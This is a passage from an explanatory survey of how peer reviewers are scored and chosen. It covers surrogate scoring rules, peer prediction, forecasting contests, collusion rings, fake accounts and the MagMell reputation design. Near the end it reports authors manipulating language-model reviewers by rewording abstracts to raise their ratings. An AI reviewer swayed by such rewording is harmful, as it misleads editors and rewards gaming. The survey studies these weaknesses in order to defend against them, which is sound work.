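| Delay | Short | Until the other reviews arrive | Months or years |
| Information required | Endorsements, and ideally who read each review | Signal probabilities, several shared works, or forecasts of peers' answers | A demand figure for each work |
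| Uninformative equilibrium | Yes: endorsers can approve everything unread | Yes, though some payments make it worthless | No, if reviewers can't influence demand |

### Correcting for known errors

An organiser can sometimes use demand to score forecasts of quality, even though demand often doesn't match quality. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) shows how to do this if the organiser knows how often each kind of mismatch occurs.

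Suppose users overlook good work 40% of the time, and bad work becomes popular 20% of the time. Ann reports a probability p that a paper is good. If the organiser scored p directly against demand, she would have a reason to forecast demand instead of quality. If she believed the paper had a 0.7 chance of being good, she would expect high demand with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48, and would report 0.48 instead of 0.7.

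Let S(p, 1) be the quadratic score her forecast would earn if the paper were known to be good, and S(p, 0) the score if it were known to be bad. The corrected payment is:

- 2S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) if demand is high
- 1.5S(p, 0) − 0.5S(p, 1) if demand is low

If the paper is good, demand is high with probability 0.6, so the average payment is

0.6 × [2S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)] + 0.4 × [1.5S(p, 0) − 0.5S(p, 1)] = S(p, 1)

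The S(p, 0) terms cancel. If the paper is bad, demand is high with probability 0.2, and the other terms cancel:

0.2 × [2S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)] + 0.8 × [1.5S(p, 0) − 0.5S(p, 1)] = S(p, 0)

On average, Ann therefore earns what she would earn if the organiser knew the paper's quality, so her best forecast is her real belief about quality. With a forecast of 0.7, she gets 1.31 points if demand is high and 0.31 if it is low. Her average is 0.91 for a good paper and 0.51 for a bad one, which are the ordinary quadratic scores for a forecast of 0.7.

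For other error rates, let a be the chance that good work is overlooked and b the chance that bad work becomes popular. The payment for high demand is [(1 − b)S(p, 1) − aS(p, 0)] ÷ (1 − a − b), and for low demand it is [(1 − a)S(p, 0) − bS(p, 1)] ÷ (1 − a − b).

The correction makes scores noisier. Ann's payment varies by one point depending on demand, whereas a score against true quality would vary by only 0.4. If her belief of 0.7 is accurate, the organiser needs about seven times as many papers to measure her average score as precisely. With error rates of 50% and 40%, payments would vary ten times as much as scores against true quality. If the two rates add up to 100%, high demand is equally likely for good and bad work, and no correction is possible.

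### Estimating the errors from other reviewers

An organiser who never observes quality can't look up these error rates. Liu and colleagues' full method instead uses a randomly chosen peer's report in place of demand, and estimates that report's error rates from how often reviewers agree. If the peer gives a probability, the organiser draws a verdict at random with that probability, so a forecast of 0.7 becomes "good" 70% of the time.

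Suppose 30% of papers are good, and reviewers call 70% of the good papers and 20% of the bad ones "good". The organiser doesn't know these three percentages, but can count verdicts across many papers. A randomly chosen reviewer says "good" 35% of the time, two reviewers of the same paper both say it 17.5% of the time, and three all say it 10.85% of the time. These figures give three equations for the three unknown percentages.

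The equations have two solutions. One is correct, and in the other, 70% of papers are good and reviewers tend to say the opposite of what they see. To choose between them, the organiser has to know whether more than half of all papers are good, which most editors could probably say.

With enough papers and reviewers, honesty is then Ann's best choice whatever rule the others follow, as long as each of them uses the same rule for every paper. This is a stronger guarantee than a truthful equilibrium. If the others' reports contain no information about quality, she earns nothing no matter what she reports.

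Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of forecasts and judgements with known answers. With the quadratic and logarithmic rules, the correlation between people's estimated and true scores was above 0.8 in nine sets. It was that high in at most six sets when people were scored against an adjusted average of everyone's forecasts, and in at most two with the determinant payment. The method also identified more of the most accurate people than the others did.

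These conditions favoured a method that learns from agreement. The sets averaged between 18 and 1,301 answers per question, compared with about three reviews for a typical paper, and the majority was right on 58% to 96% of the questions. *Replication Markets* (2020) tried the method on forecasts about scientific claims, but acknowledges that without ground truth, little can be concluded about whether the method found the best experts.

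### When the errors follow polish

Liu and colleagues' proof requires that, for work of a given true quality, the reference outcome's errors be unrelated to the reviewer's signal, so knowing the average error rates isn't enough.

Suppose half of all papers are good. Four in five good papers are polished, and so are one in five bad papers. The chance of high demand is:

| | Polished | Rough |
|---|---|---|
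| Good quality | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Bad quality | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Overall, users still overlook 40% of good papers and 20% of bad papers still become popular, so the organiser uses the same corrected payment as before. Ann reads a polished paper and is certain that it is bad, but demand for it will be high with probability 0.6. If she honestly forecasts 0, she gets −1 point if demand is high and 1.5 if it is low, so she expects 0 points. If she falsely forecasts 1, she gets 2 points if demand is high and −0.5 if it is low, so she expects 1 point. A score against true quality would have given her 1 point for the honest forecast and 0 for the false one.

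In this example, Ann always does best to forecast 1 for a polished paper and 0 for a rough one, whatever she thinks of its quality. The scores are also a poor basis for selecting reviewers, because someone who looked only at polish would average 1.2 points per paper despite being wrong about a fifth of the papers, while someone who judged quality perfectly and reported it honestly would average 1.

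Liu and colleagues borrowed their correction from machine learning, where wrongly labelled training data poses a similar problem. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) reports that methods for handling wrong labels generally fail on real data when the errors depend on an item's features. Such errors seem to be common. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a statistical test showing that they occur in Clothing1M, a popular dataset.

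The organiser could use separate error rates for polished and rough papers. This would restore the guarantee if polish were the only problem, but the scores would be very noisy. Among polished papers, users overlook 30% of the good ones, and 60% of the bad ones become popular. These rates total 90%, so payments would again vary ten times as much as scores computed from true quality. The organiser would also need to measure every other feature that affects both demand and Ann's opinion, such as a famous author's name.

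Estimating the error rates from reviewers' agreement doesn't avoid this problem. If all reviewers judge the essay by its writing, the method will estimate their error rate at about 10%, which is how often they misjudge the writing, even though they are wrong about the quality 26% of the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no mechanism can guarantee honest forecasts without ground truth if reviewers share side information of this kind.

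### What the proofs guarantee

A proper score for demand guarantees an incentive to be honest only about demand, and a reviewer can forecast demand accurately while knowing that the paper is wrong. A surrogate score extends this guarantee to beliefs about quality, but only if the organiser uses the correct error rates and the errors are unrelated to what reviewers see.

Peer prediction proofs are only about whether people report their signals honestly. None of them applies to endorsement, where a review can influence the endorsements used to score it. An organiser who wants to rely on endorsements has to find out how endorsers behave, for example by showing them some reviews with invented errors and counting how many of those reviews they endorse.

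## Choosing reviewers from noisy scores

Those proofs concern a reviewer's average payment, but an editor deciding whom to invite sees only a few scores for each reviewer. Suppose careful reviewers agree with a peer 58% of the time, as in the essay example, and guessers agree 50% of the time. Over n independent comparisons, the standard error of a guesser's agreement rate is 0.5 ÷ √n. The gap of 8 percentage points equals two standard errors when n is about 156. A reviewer who handles six papers a year, each with two other reviewers, supplies 12 comparisons a year and would need 13 years to supply 156.

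Choosing from a large pool makes the problem worse. Suppose 20 of an editor's 200 reviewers are careful and the other 180 guess, and the editor keeps everyone who agrees with peers at least 58% of the time.

| Comparisons per reviewer | Careful reviewers kept, out of 20 | Guessers kept, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 70 |
| 156 | 10 | 4 |

After one year, most of the people the editor keeps are guessers who got lucky. Forecasting tournaments have a similar problem. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) reports simulations in which the winner of a large tournament was less likely than one might expect to be among the few best forecasters.

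### Measurement integrity

A payment rule has measurement integrity if the payments people actually receive are a good measure of the quality of their reports. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) introduced the term in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* and tested several rules on peer grading, where students grade each other's work. They point out that a student who deserves a B would not accept an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F as equivalent to a B.

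In simulations of peer grading, 500 students each graded four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. The students were honest but differed in effort and leniency. The simplest rule, which penalises students for the squared distance between their grade and the average grade for the same submission, was among the best. As assignments accumulated, its payments tracked students' real errors almost perfectly. Most peer prediction payments did worse than this rule, and worse even than a plain bonus for agreement. The determinant payment requires two graders to share at least 22 submissions on an eleven-point scale, so it would have paid everyone zero without major changes to the setting.

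Burrell and Schoenebeck then used more than 10,000 peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University. The results were noisier, but the same rules tended to do best. But some of the "true" grades came from an algorithm that used the peer grades as an input, which gave an advantage to any rule that rewards students for giving grades close to their peers' grades.

Students could also easily exploit the simplest rule, raising their rank by moving each grade halfway toward the mark they expected an average submission to get. One peer prediction payment resisted every kind of misreporting that Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated, and still measured quality fairly well. It used a statistical model of each grader's leniency and reliability, which made up for some of the missing data.

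### When only the best score wins

Suppose an editor will invite whichever of two people forecasts a paper's citations better. Ann thinks the paper has a 0.8 chance of reaching twenty citations, and she knows that Ben will say 0.9. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) uses these two forecasts to show how a contest can reward exaggeration. If Ann says 0.8, she beats Ben only if the paper misses twenty citations, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Saying 0.95 lowers her expected quadratic score from 0.84 to 0.82, but she then beats him if the paper reaches twenty, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

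Real contestants do this. The winner of a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball games described modelling the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searching for the forecasts most likely to win a prize.

Contests with more events do not always solve the problem. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that a forecaster who is far ahead can gain by being too cautious. In one case, an expert knows that each event has either a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance, while everyone else forecasts 0.5. To win with honest forecasts, the expert needs more than 70% of the events to go the likelier way, but forecasting 0.7 and 0.3 instead lowers that threshold to 60%.

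With 32 events, the honest expert would lose about one contest in 1,200, and the cautious one about one in 180,000. The editor would almost certainly pick the right person either way, but the cautious expert would forecast 0.7 while knowing that the chance is 0.9. Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants stay nearly honest if each has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about both the rival's forecasts and the outcomes.

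Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best choice for every belief unless it uses chance. There are infinitely many probabilities that a forecaster could report but only finitely many ways for the contest to turn out, so some false forecasts must do as well as honest ones. Their remedy is a lottery in which each of n forecasters wins with probability

1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n

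Ann's chance of winning now rises in proportion to her score, so a proper scoring rule gives her a reason to be honest again. She estimates that her chance is 50.5% if she says 0.8 and 49.4% if she says 0.95.

The lottery encourages honest forecasts but is unlikely to pick the best forecaster from a large group. Among 200 reviewers, even a perfect forecaster would have at most a 1% chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose holding a separate lottery for each paper and selecting whoever wins the most. With enough unrelated papers, this almost always selects the best forecaster. The organiser can also rank everyone by number of wins.

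An editor may need many papers to identify the better reviewer. In the first citation example, careful reading raised a reviewer's average score from 0.75 to 0.79. This reviewer would win 52% of the lotteries against someone who always forecasts 0.5, and that lead would equal two standard errors after 2,500 papers. If the editor compared the scores directly, about 84 papers would be enough.

### Thresholds and prizes in peer prediction

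Peer prediction has the same problem when an organiser uses scores to decide whom to invite. Suppose Ann and Ben review two essays, and the organiser applies the 2013 payment twice, using each essay once to reward agreement and once to penalise it. Ann's average score can range from −1 to 1, and the organiser stops inviting anyone who scores −1. If Ann reviews honestly, she scores −1 about 9% of the time, when she and Ben each call one essay good but choose different ones. She can avoid ever scoring −1 by calling both essays good without reading them.

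In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) look for payments that avoid this. Like the payment for rankings described earlier, a stochastically dominant payment gives an honest reviewer the best chance of reaching any given score, as long as the other reviewers are honest too.

The organiser can get this property by turning Ann's total score into her chance of winning a single prize. She then either wins or doesn't, so the strategy with the highest average score also gives her the best chance of winning. But the lottery reduces sensitivity, which is how much a reviewer's average score rises with effort, divided by the standard deviation of the score. Replacing a bonus for agreement on 100 papers with one lottery removes nine-tenths of the sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues recover some of the lost sensitivity by splitting the papers into groups and holding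 a lottery for each.

They also propose a payment for yes-or-no verdicts called enforced agreement, which doesn't need a lottery. The organiser decides in advance how many of Ann's verdicts should be "good". If the number is five out of ten and she calls seven papers good, the organiser picks two of the seven at random and changes them to "bad", then pays her for agreeing with Ben. She can't gain by repeating the more common verdict, because the organiser would change the extra ones.

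In tests based on real labelling data, enforced agreement was usually the most sensitive of the stochastically dominant payments for yes-or-no questions. With more than two possible answers, it no longer guarantees stochastic dominance. The payment for rankings still does, and in simulations by Chen and colleagues that payment was more sensitive than every alternative they tested, including enforced agreement.

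These guarantees suit a fixed threshold better than a competition for a fixed number of places. If there are only ten places and the organiser scores Ben by comparing him with Ann, she may be able to get ahead by lowering his score. The organiser could avoid this by comparing reviewers only with people who aren't competing for the same places.

### Agreement with the consensus

An editor can also use past scores to decide how much weight to give each reviewer's opinion. *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) tested this on data from the 2023 Conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience (CCN), where 589 authors reviewed 527 abstracts and each abstract received about nine reviews. The correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same abstract was only 0.16, compared with 0.36 for full papers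 at ICLR 2023. Correcting the CCN scores for reviewers' habits, such as leniency, raised the correlation only slightly.

The researchers measured a CCN reviewer's quality by how close their scores came to the average of everyone else's. Reviewers whose own abstracts were highly rated were no better by this measure than other reviewers (correlation −0.02). The relation looked like an inverted U, with reviewers whose abstracts ranked near the middle coming closest to the consensus and those in the top and bottom tenths further away.

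Zahorodnii and colleagues combined the reviews by giving each reviewer a weight of 1 divided by their average squared distance from the consensus. They calculated the weights from other abstracts, then tested how well a few weighted reviews predicted the average of all the reviews. The squared error was 0.046, compared with 0.055 for a simple average. Weighting reviewers by the scores of their own abstracts made no difference. They could not repeat the test on ICLR data because it did not identify the same reviewer across papers.

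Distance from the consensus can be misleading when reviewers agree so little. With a correlation of 0.16, only about 16% of the variation in scores comes from the abstracts. A reviewer who read nothing and gave every abstract the overall average would differ from the consensus only by that 16%, while a typical honest reviewer would differ by the other 84%. The first reviewer would seem about five times as accurate. Some of the improvement from weighting, and perhaps some of the inverted U, may come from reviewers who avoid extreme scores.

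The editor could fix this by checking whether a reviewer's scores rise and fall with the consensus. But the reasoning would still be circular, because it judges reviewers by their own average opinion. If most of them miss the mistake in Ann's proof, her correct review lowers her weight, and their opinion counts for even more on the next paper. Zahorodnii and colleagues acknowledge that average opinion can't show how well a finding will last. They also warn against using this measure directly on a reviewing platform, because reviewers could raise their weight by copying the popular score.

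They propose that reviewers rate each other's reviews instead. The platform groups reviewers with similar ratings and estimates how accurate each group is, which requires less data per person and makes copying less rewarding. In simulations with about three reviews per paper, this method predicted papers' true quality better than a simple average did. Weighting reviewers by their distance from the consensus did worse than the simple average. Simple up or down votes worked almost as well as detailed ratings.

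But the simulation assumes that ratings are correct on average and that good reviewers are also good at rating reviews. The experiment with padded reviews gives reason to doubt the first assumption. As the share of simulated users who scored at random rose toward 80%, the ratings also stopped distinguishing them from the other users.

### Weighting reviewers or excluding them

A weak reviewer can still provide useful information. Suppose three reviewers make independent errors with variances of 1, 1 and 4. The error variance of their simple average is 0.67. Excluding the third reviewer reduces it to 0.50, but keeping that reviewer at a quarter of the weight given to each of the others reduces it to 0.44.

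In simulations by Zahorodnii and colleagues, using only the top fifth of reviewers was about as accurate as weighting everyone, but it produced sufficiently certain scores for only 45% of papers, compared with 60% under weighting. Weighting works less well for reviewers who are consistently biased, because a reviewer who always praises friends pushes the score in the wrong direction even with a small weight.

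As with weighted endorsements, reviewers may misreport to reduce the influence of someone who is judging them. Lev and colleagues describe a reviewer who expects a harsh judgement from another reviewer. If both also review a third person's proposal, the first can deliberately disagree about it to make the second look unreliable. In one version of their weights, only people who review the same proposal can affect each other's weight, so an organiser could prevent this by not assigning the same proposal to two people when one is judging the other.

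### Newcomers

One option for weighting a reviewer with no record is to treat newcomers as average at first and rely more on their own scores as these accumulate. In a pool where half the reviewers are careful and half guess, the average agreement rate is 54%. The usual statistical adjustment for this much variation adds 156 imaginary comparisons at that average to everyone's record. A newcomer who agreed with peers in 9 of 12 comparisons would then have an estimated rate of 55.5%, lower than the 57.2% for a veteran who agreed in 58% of 624 comparisons.

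This protects the editor from newcomers who scored well by luck, but if the editor always invites the people with the highest estimates, good newcomers never get to build a record. The editor has to reserve some invitations for newcomers, preferably on papers that several proven reviewers are also reading.

Every reviewer on a new platform is a newcomer. Zahorodnii and colleagues simulated a platform that started with the best 500 reviewers available and added 2,000 others each year. It scored papers more accurately than a platform that started with 500 random reviewers, but the advantage faded over several years. The organiser would need some other way to find the first 500.

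### Choosing by publication record

Many people who have never reviewed have published papers, which an organiser can compare with a new submission. *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers* (Amado Olivo, Jerabkova and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 435 proposals for telescope time at the European Southern Observatory. Each team had named one of its investigators as a reviewer, which made a pool of 379 people. For each proposal, the researchers ranked the whole pool by expertise with several methods and checked where each method placed the team's own reviewer.

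| Method | Own reviewer in the top 25 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words, with rare words counting more | 79.5% | 4 |
| Keywords that reviewers chose for themselves | 70.3% | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024 | 51.5% | 24 |

Random ranking would put the right person in the top 25 about 7% of the time. In informal tests, newer reasoning models did about as well as GPT-4o mini. Word matching also agreed best with reviewers' own statements of which proposals they had expertise in, though the differences between methods were smaller.

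The test may favour word matching, since people tend to use the same phrases in their proposals and their papers. Amado Olivo and colleagues acknowledge that authorship may reveal a person's vocabulary better than their wider understanding of a field. They add that self-reported expertise depends on how people see their own knowledge.

Even a perfect subject match shows only that someone works on the topic. Two astronomers with equally relevant publications rank equally high, even if one spends a day checking the calculations and the other skims the abstract. The closest match may also be a rival or former co-author of the applicants. An organiser can use publications to choose twenty plausible reviewers from thousands of strangers, but needs evidence from their reviews to choose among the twenty.

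## Collusion, fake identities and retaliation

An editor can rely on a publication record only if it belongs to the person who offers it. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok et al., 2025) reports that in 2024 and 2025, staff at OpenReview, a platform that runs reviewing for most leading AI conferences, found 94 reviewer profiles with false identities. Dishonest authors signed up under other researchers' names and publications, got assigned to review the papers they had submitted themselves, and praised them. All 94 profiles had confirmed email addresses, 92 of them at reputable universities. In many cases, the dishonest author had created a university email alias that resembled the other researcher's name.

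Shah and colleagues suggest checking that a reviewer uses the same account that submitted their earlier publications, and asking established researchers to vouch for newcomers. Checking everyone by hand would be slow. For example, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had 28,000 people on its reviewing committee (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*).

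### Pacts and personal ties

Authors can also team up. In a 2021 article in Communications of the ACM, Michael Littman described a collusion ring at a computer science conference. Its members told each other the titles of their anonymous papers, hid their connections, asked to review each other's work and wrote very positive reviews. Some threatened honest reviewers by email, and some changed their displayed names during discussions, perhaps to avoid a reputation for supporting weak papers.

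Members of a ring can also trade endorsements of reviews, as B and C did when they doubled their reputations by endorsing only each other. An organiser can make this harder by deciding who judges whose work. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) studies assignments that avoid loops, such as Ann reviewing Ben's paper, Ben reviewing Cara's and Cara reviewing Ann's. Members could still repay favours at the next conference.

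Existing collusion rings are hard to detect. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) tests detection algorithms on artificial rings planted in realistic records of which papers reviewers had asked to review. Every algorithm missed some rings that were larger than any honest group with a similar pattern of requests.

Personal ties can bias reviewers even without their agreeing to collude. *Social Structures and Reputation in Expert Review Systems* (Chung, Kim and Lim, 2020) reports an economics experiment in which two producers competed for market share and two raters evaluated each of them. Raters gave biased ratings to help a producer they knew, and did so more when bias did less damage to their reputation. But when both raters knew the same producer, biased ratings were much less likely. The researchers attribute this to raters' dislike of favouring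 a producer more than the other rater does.

This supports attaching a reputation penalty to biased reviews. It is a poor reason to send a paper to two of the author's friends, because they could agree to favour it, and each would lose the reluctance to do so once they knew the other would too.

### Agreed reports

A proof that truthful reporting is an equilibrium shows that no reviewer gains by misreporting alone, but a group that agrees on what to report may still gain. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han and Tao, 2025) works out how large a group has to be before it gains by misreporting.

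In their example, the 2005 method scores each of 100 reviewers against all the others, and each reviewer receives the average of those scores. Honest reviewers average 0.627 points. If 40 reviewers agree to report "good" every time, they average 0.682. Colluding reviewers lose points when the organiser compares them with honest reviewers and gain points when it compares them with each other, so small groups lose overall, and no group of 27 or fewer can gain by colluding.

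Most papers have about three reviewers, so two colluders are enough. The table shows what each of two colluders earns under the same payment, for the essay from earlier sections, if everyone else is honest.

| What the two colluders do | Three reviewers in total | Ten reviewers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.756 | 0.756 |
| Always report "good" | 0.784 | 0.752 |
| Both report what one of them found | 0.790 | 0.764 |

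The last row drops Han and Tao's assumption that colluders agree on a plan before reading and cannot talk afterwards. If one colluder reads and shares the signal with the other, the two always match each other, and they match honest reviewers as often as they would have anyway. They gain however many honest reviewers there are, and only one of them has to read. The 2013 payment, which made constant answers worthless, is even more vulnerable to this. When the organiser compares the pair with each other, they average 0.5 points instead of 0.08.

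Other work on collusion has the same problem. *It Takes Two* (2024), which applies peer prediction to checking blockchain computations, allows for colluders who pay each other, but describes several difficulties when they also share what they have seen. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic systems for software agents, defines collusion resistance by two numbers, the size of the largest coalition a mechanism covers and the most that coalition can gain. In the essay example with three reviewers, a pair who always report "good" gain 0.054 points between them. At $1,560 per point, the rate needed to cover the $20 cost of a reading, that is about $85, and the pair also save $40 by not reading.

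The simplest defence is to keep friends apart. If the organiser draws three reviewers for a paper at random from a pool of 1,000, and Ann is one of them, the chance that Ben is another is only 0.2%. But most of the 1,000 will know little about the paper's subject, and a pool of specialists may contain only a dozen people.

### Fake accounts

One person with two accounts can collude without needing anyone else's trust. Fake accounts do the most damage to endorsement reputation because they can endorse each other. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that no symmetric reputation system can resist them. A symmetric system uses only the pattern of endorsements and treats all accounts alike, as a plain count or ordinary PageRank does.

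Suppose an attacker creates one fake account for every real reviewer and makes the fake accounts endorse each other in exactly the same pattern as the real ones. A symmetric system can't distinguish the copy from the original, so it gives the attacker's copy of the best reviewer the same reputation as the real one.

The organiser can break the symmetry by naming some trusted accounts and letting all reputation start from them. The copied network then gets nothing unless an honest reviewer endorses one of its members. Suppose honest reviewers do pass 0.01 of all reputation to a group of fake accounts that endorse only each other. With the trusted accounts supplying 15% of reputation and endorsements distributing the rest, the group's total m satisfies

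m = 0.85 × (m + 0.01)

which gives about 0.057, however many fake accounts there are. If the trusted accounts supplied 50%, the total would be only 0.01. But reputation would then fade quickly with distance. After three endorsements in a row, 12.5% of it would be left, compared with 61% before, so a good reviewer whom the trusted people know only indirectly would get little credit. *MeritRank* (2022) describes this trade-off between resistance to fake accounts and accuracy.

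Demand prediction has a different weakness. Someone with 16 accounts can give each one a different set of yes-or-no forecasts for the same four papers. One account will get all four right, and its owner can abandon the other 15. The organiser needs either a longer record from each account or a limit on new accounts.

### Hostile scores and threats

A reviewer can also move up the ranking by lowering rivals' scores. Under endorsement, the rater usually faces no penalty for a hostile rating. Under the 2013 payment, the rater loses as much as the rival. If Ben reverses his verdicts on the papers he shares with Ann, both their scores on those comparisons fall from 0.08 to −0.08. Under demand prediction, Ben can't lower Ann's score without changing the demand.

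In *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026) look for groups of reviewers who collude to lower rivals' scores. They delete a suspected group's reviews and recalculate the results. If a rival's paper has scores of 8, 7 and 3, and the 3 came from the group, deleting it raises the average from 6 to 7.5. They add up these changes over all papers by people outside the group and compare the total with the totals for random groups of the same size. An honest group of unusually strict specialists would also stand out, so a high total is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove guilt. The method works only if most reviewers are honest. Real reviews are confidential and not labelled for collusion, so the researchers tested the method on rings they had planted themselves.

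The threat of retaliation keeps criticism out of the record. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites eBay, where feedback was overwhelmingly positive, largely reciprocal and biased by fear of retaliation. Junior researchers have similar reasons not to criticise senior ones in public. An endorsement reputation built on such ratings would mostly measure how afraid people are to offend a researcher.

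A journal can protect critics by keeping their names private while it updates their records, but an open network has no editor to do this. Prost aims to let reviewers sign each review with a new pseudonym and still have all their reviews count toward one record, but has not found a cryptographic method that meets all the requirements.

### Faking demand

Hostile scores and threats do little harm to a reviewer's reputation for predicting demand, but reviewers can raise that reputation by buying the works they review. In the essay example, a reviewer who judged both quality and writing scored 0.046 points more per forecast than one who always answered 0.5. A reviewer who reads nothing, but buys enough copies of one essay in five to guarantee high demand for it, scores 0.05 points more per forecast than the one who always answers 0.5.

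A script can fake downloads. Faking citations takes more work, but it happens. Prost's review of earlier research mentions citation cartels, whose members cite each other, and fabricated documents that inflated citation counts after Google Scholar indexed them. Prost's own design ignores downloads and self-citations, and gives less weight to citations from within a paper's research community.

Praise that looks honest can also create demand for a paper. In one of Prost's simulations, reviewers staked some of their reputation on each judgement, and an endorsement made a paper more visible. When the system scored reviewers by citation counts, those who endorsed papers at random gained a little reputation and honest ones gained none. When it compared each paper's citations with the number expected from its independent readers, honest endorsers gained 1.3% of their stake on average and random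 endorsers lost 1.3%.

### Judging an account by its weakest signal

Each of these defences deals with one kind of attack, but an attacker can combine several kinds. Prost therefore proposes measuring several signals for each account and using the lowest as the account's reputation. This is part of MagMell, a system for publishing papers and assessing them afterwards. Prost has specified and partly simulated MagMell, but nobody has built it.

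Suppose an account scores 50 for citations and 50 for support from outside its research community. Each use of a citation pact adds 1 point to the citation score and takes 3 from the outside-support score, while a second trick adds 1 point to outside support and takes 3 from citations. Either trick lowers the minimum of the two scores, and no mixture can raise both, because every use lowers their sum. If each trick instead added 3 points and took away 1, using both once would raise both scores by 2. Taking the minimum would then give no protection unless each use had a downside worth at least 1 point to the attacker.

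Prost proves a general version of this. Close to an account's honest scores, gaming brings no immediate gain if and only if there is a weighted average of the account's weakest signals that no trick raises by more than the trick costs. The designer can use the minimum without knowing the weights, but has to choose signals for which such weights exist.

The condition covers only the weakest signals, so accounts with uneven signals still have a reason to cheat. An account with 30 for citations and 60 for outside support could use the first pact to bring both signals to 37.5. In Prost's linear model, if suitable weights exist for the full set of signals, the gain cannot exceed the difference between an account's highest and lowest honest signals, which is 30 here.

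The simulations compared taking the minimum of the signals with other ways of combining them. The first two numeric columns show how many percentile points a newcomer's rank changes when fake accounts cite them, ignoring the cost of the attack. The last column shows how well rank matches quality among honest accounts.

| Rule | 20 fake citations | 400 fake citations | Correlation of rank with quality |
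|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −60.0 | −61.8 | 0.51 |
| Average | +14.6 | +42.0 | 0.62 |
| Geometric mean | −25.9 | −16.0 | 0.57 |
| Citations only | +15.9 | +39.0 | 0.56 |

Under the minimum, the fake citations backfire because they come from accounts that nobody trusts. However, the minimum ranks honest people less accurately, especially when citations are only weakly related to quality. The correlation then falls to 0.31, compared with 0.49 for the average. The geometric mean also made every simulated attack lose rank, and it ranked honest accounts better than the minimum did. Prost does not claim that the minimum is preferable to the geometric mean.

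Each attacker in these simulations used one fixed method. According to the theory, the real danger is mixtures of methods, and Prost has planned but not run a test of these. The simulations also ranked authors rather than reviewers. MagMell would rate reviewers by a minimum too, using signals such as the accuracy of their past judgements, but none of the three simulated attacks involved those signals.

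In another simulation, a large ring, made up of 5% of the authors, ranked 45 points above honest authors of the same quality. Flagging the most unusual 2% of accounts reduced this lead only to 34 points, because the ring was too large to be unusual. A fixed limit on how many favours an author could return put the ring 27 points below honest authors. But 23% of honest accounts would have ranked higher if their owners had abandoned them and opened new ones, so the design still depends on making new identities hard to create.

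### Critics who never get credit

MagMell would later check each judgement against the reactions of readers from other research communities. In the simulation, this check worked much better for endorsements than for criticisms. Under the default rules, 98% of honest criticisms never received a result, compared with 51% of honest endorsements. By the time of the check, criticised papers had an average of 1.4 independent readers, compared with 79 for endorsed papers.

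Criticisms mostly went unsettled because few people read weak papers in the first place, not because criticism drove readers away. When Prost removed the effect of criticism on a paper's visibility, 97% of criticisms still went unsettled. Reserving 15% of everyone's reading for criticised papers reduced this to 81%, but the correlation between rank and quality fell from 0.85 to 0.73. Prost suggests using replication reports or randomly chosen panels instead, but has tested neither. Without a working way to settle criticisms, a reviewer who is good at finding mistakes would risk retaliation and earn almost no reputation for it.

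### Machine-written reviews

Peer prediction can reward reviewers for using the same language model, and banning the models doesn't stop everyone. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference with more than 17,000 reviewers. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under a ban on language models said they had used one. Compared with a policy allowing limited use, the ban made almost no difference to scores or decisions.

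Using different models doesn't make the reviews independent either. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 conference submissions. A single model agreed with human reviewers about as well as another human did, but eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 humans. The models' errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors, and none of six remedies both restored independent judgement and improved the scores.

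Authors can also manipulate the models' reviews. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) found that rewording a paper's abstract, without changing the science, raised one model's average rating by 1.31 points out of 10. The rewording took about five minutes and $1.

Language models also make fake reviewers easier to run, since each account can now produce a plausible review of anything. Prost would reject reviews that arrive too soon after the reviewer first opens the paper. At an average reading speed of 238 words a minute, a 7,000-word paper takes about 29 minutes, so a review submitted after five minutes can't come from a full reading. But software can wait before submitting, so MagMell would also limit how many words each account can claim to have read in a week. An attacker could get around that limit by opening more accounts.

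## Schemes that combine endorsement, prediction and later checks

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, scores people on whether they approve of the notes that others later approve of, so it combines endorsement with a forecast of other people's opinions. X publishes the ratings and the code, and outsiders have therefore studied the programme closely. Three other schemes combine these methods differently.

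| Scheme | People to score | Reference outcome | When it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Notes | Volunteers who rate notes | The note's final status | Often within hours |
| Replication Markets, trading | Traders who forecast whether a study will replicate | An actual replication | After the replication |
| Replication Markets, surveys | People who answer the same question in a survey | Other people's forecasts | When the survey closes |
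| The Unjournal | Paid evaluators of research papers | The journal that publishes the paper | Often years later |
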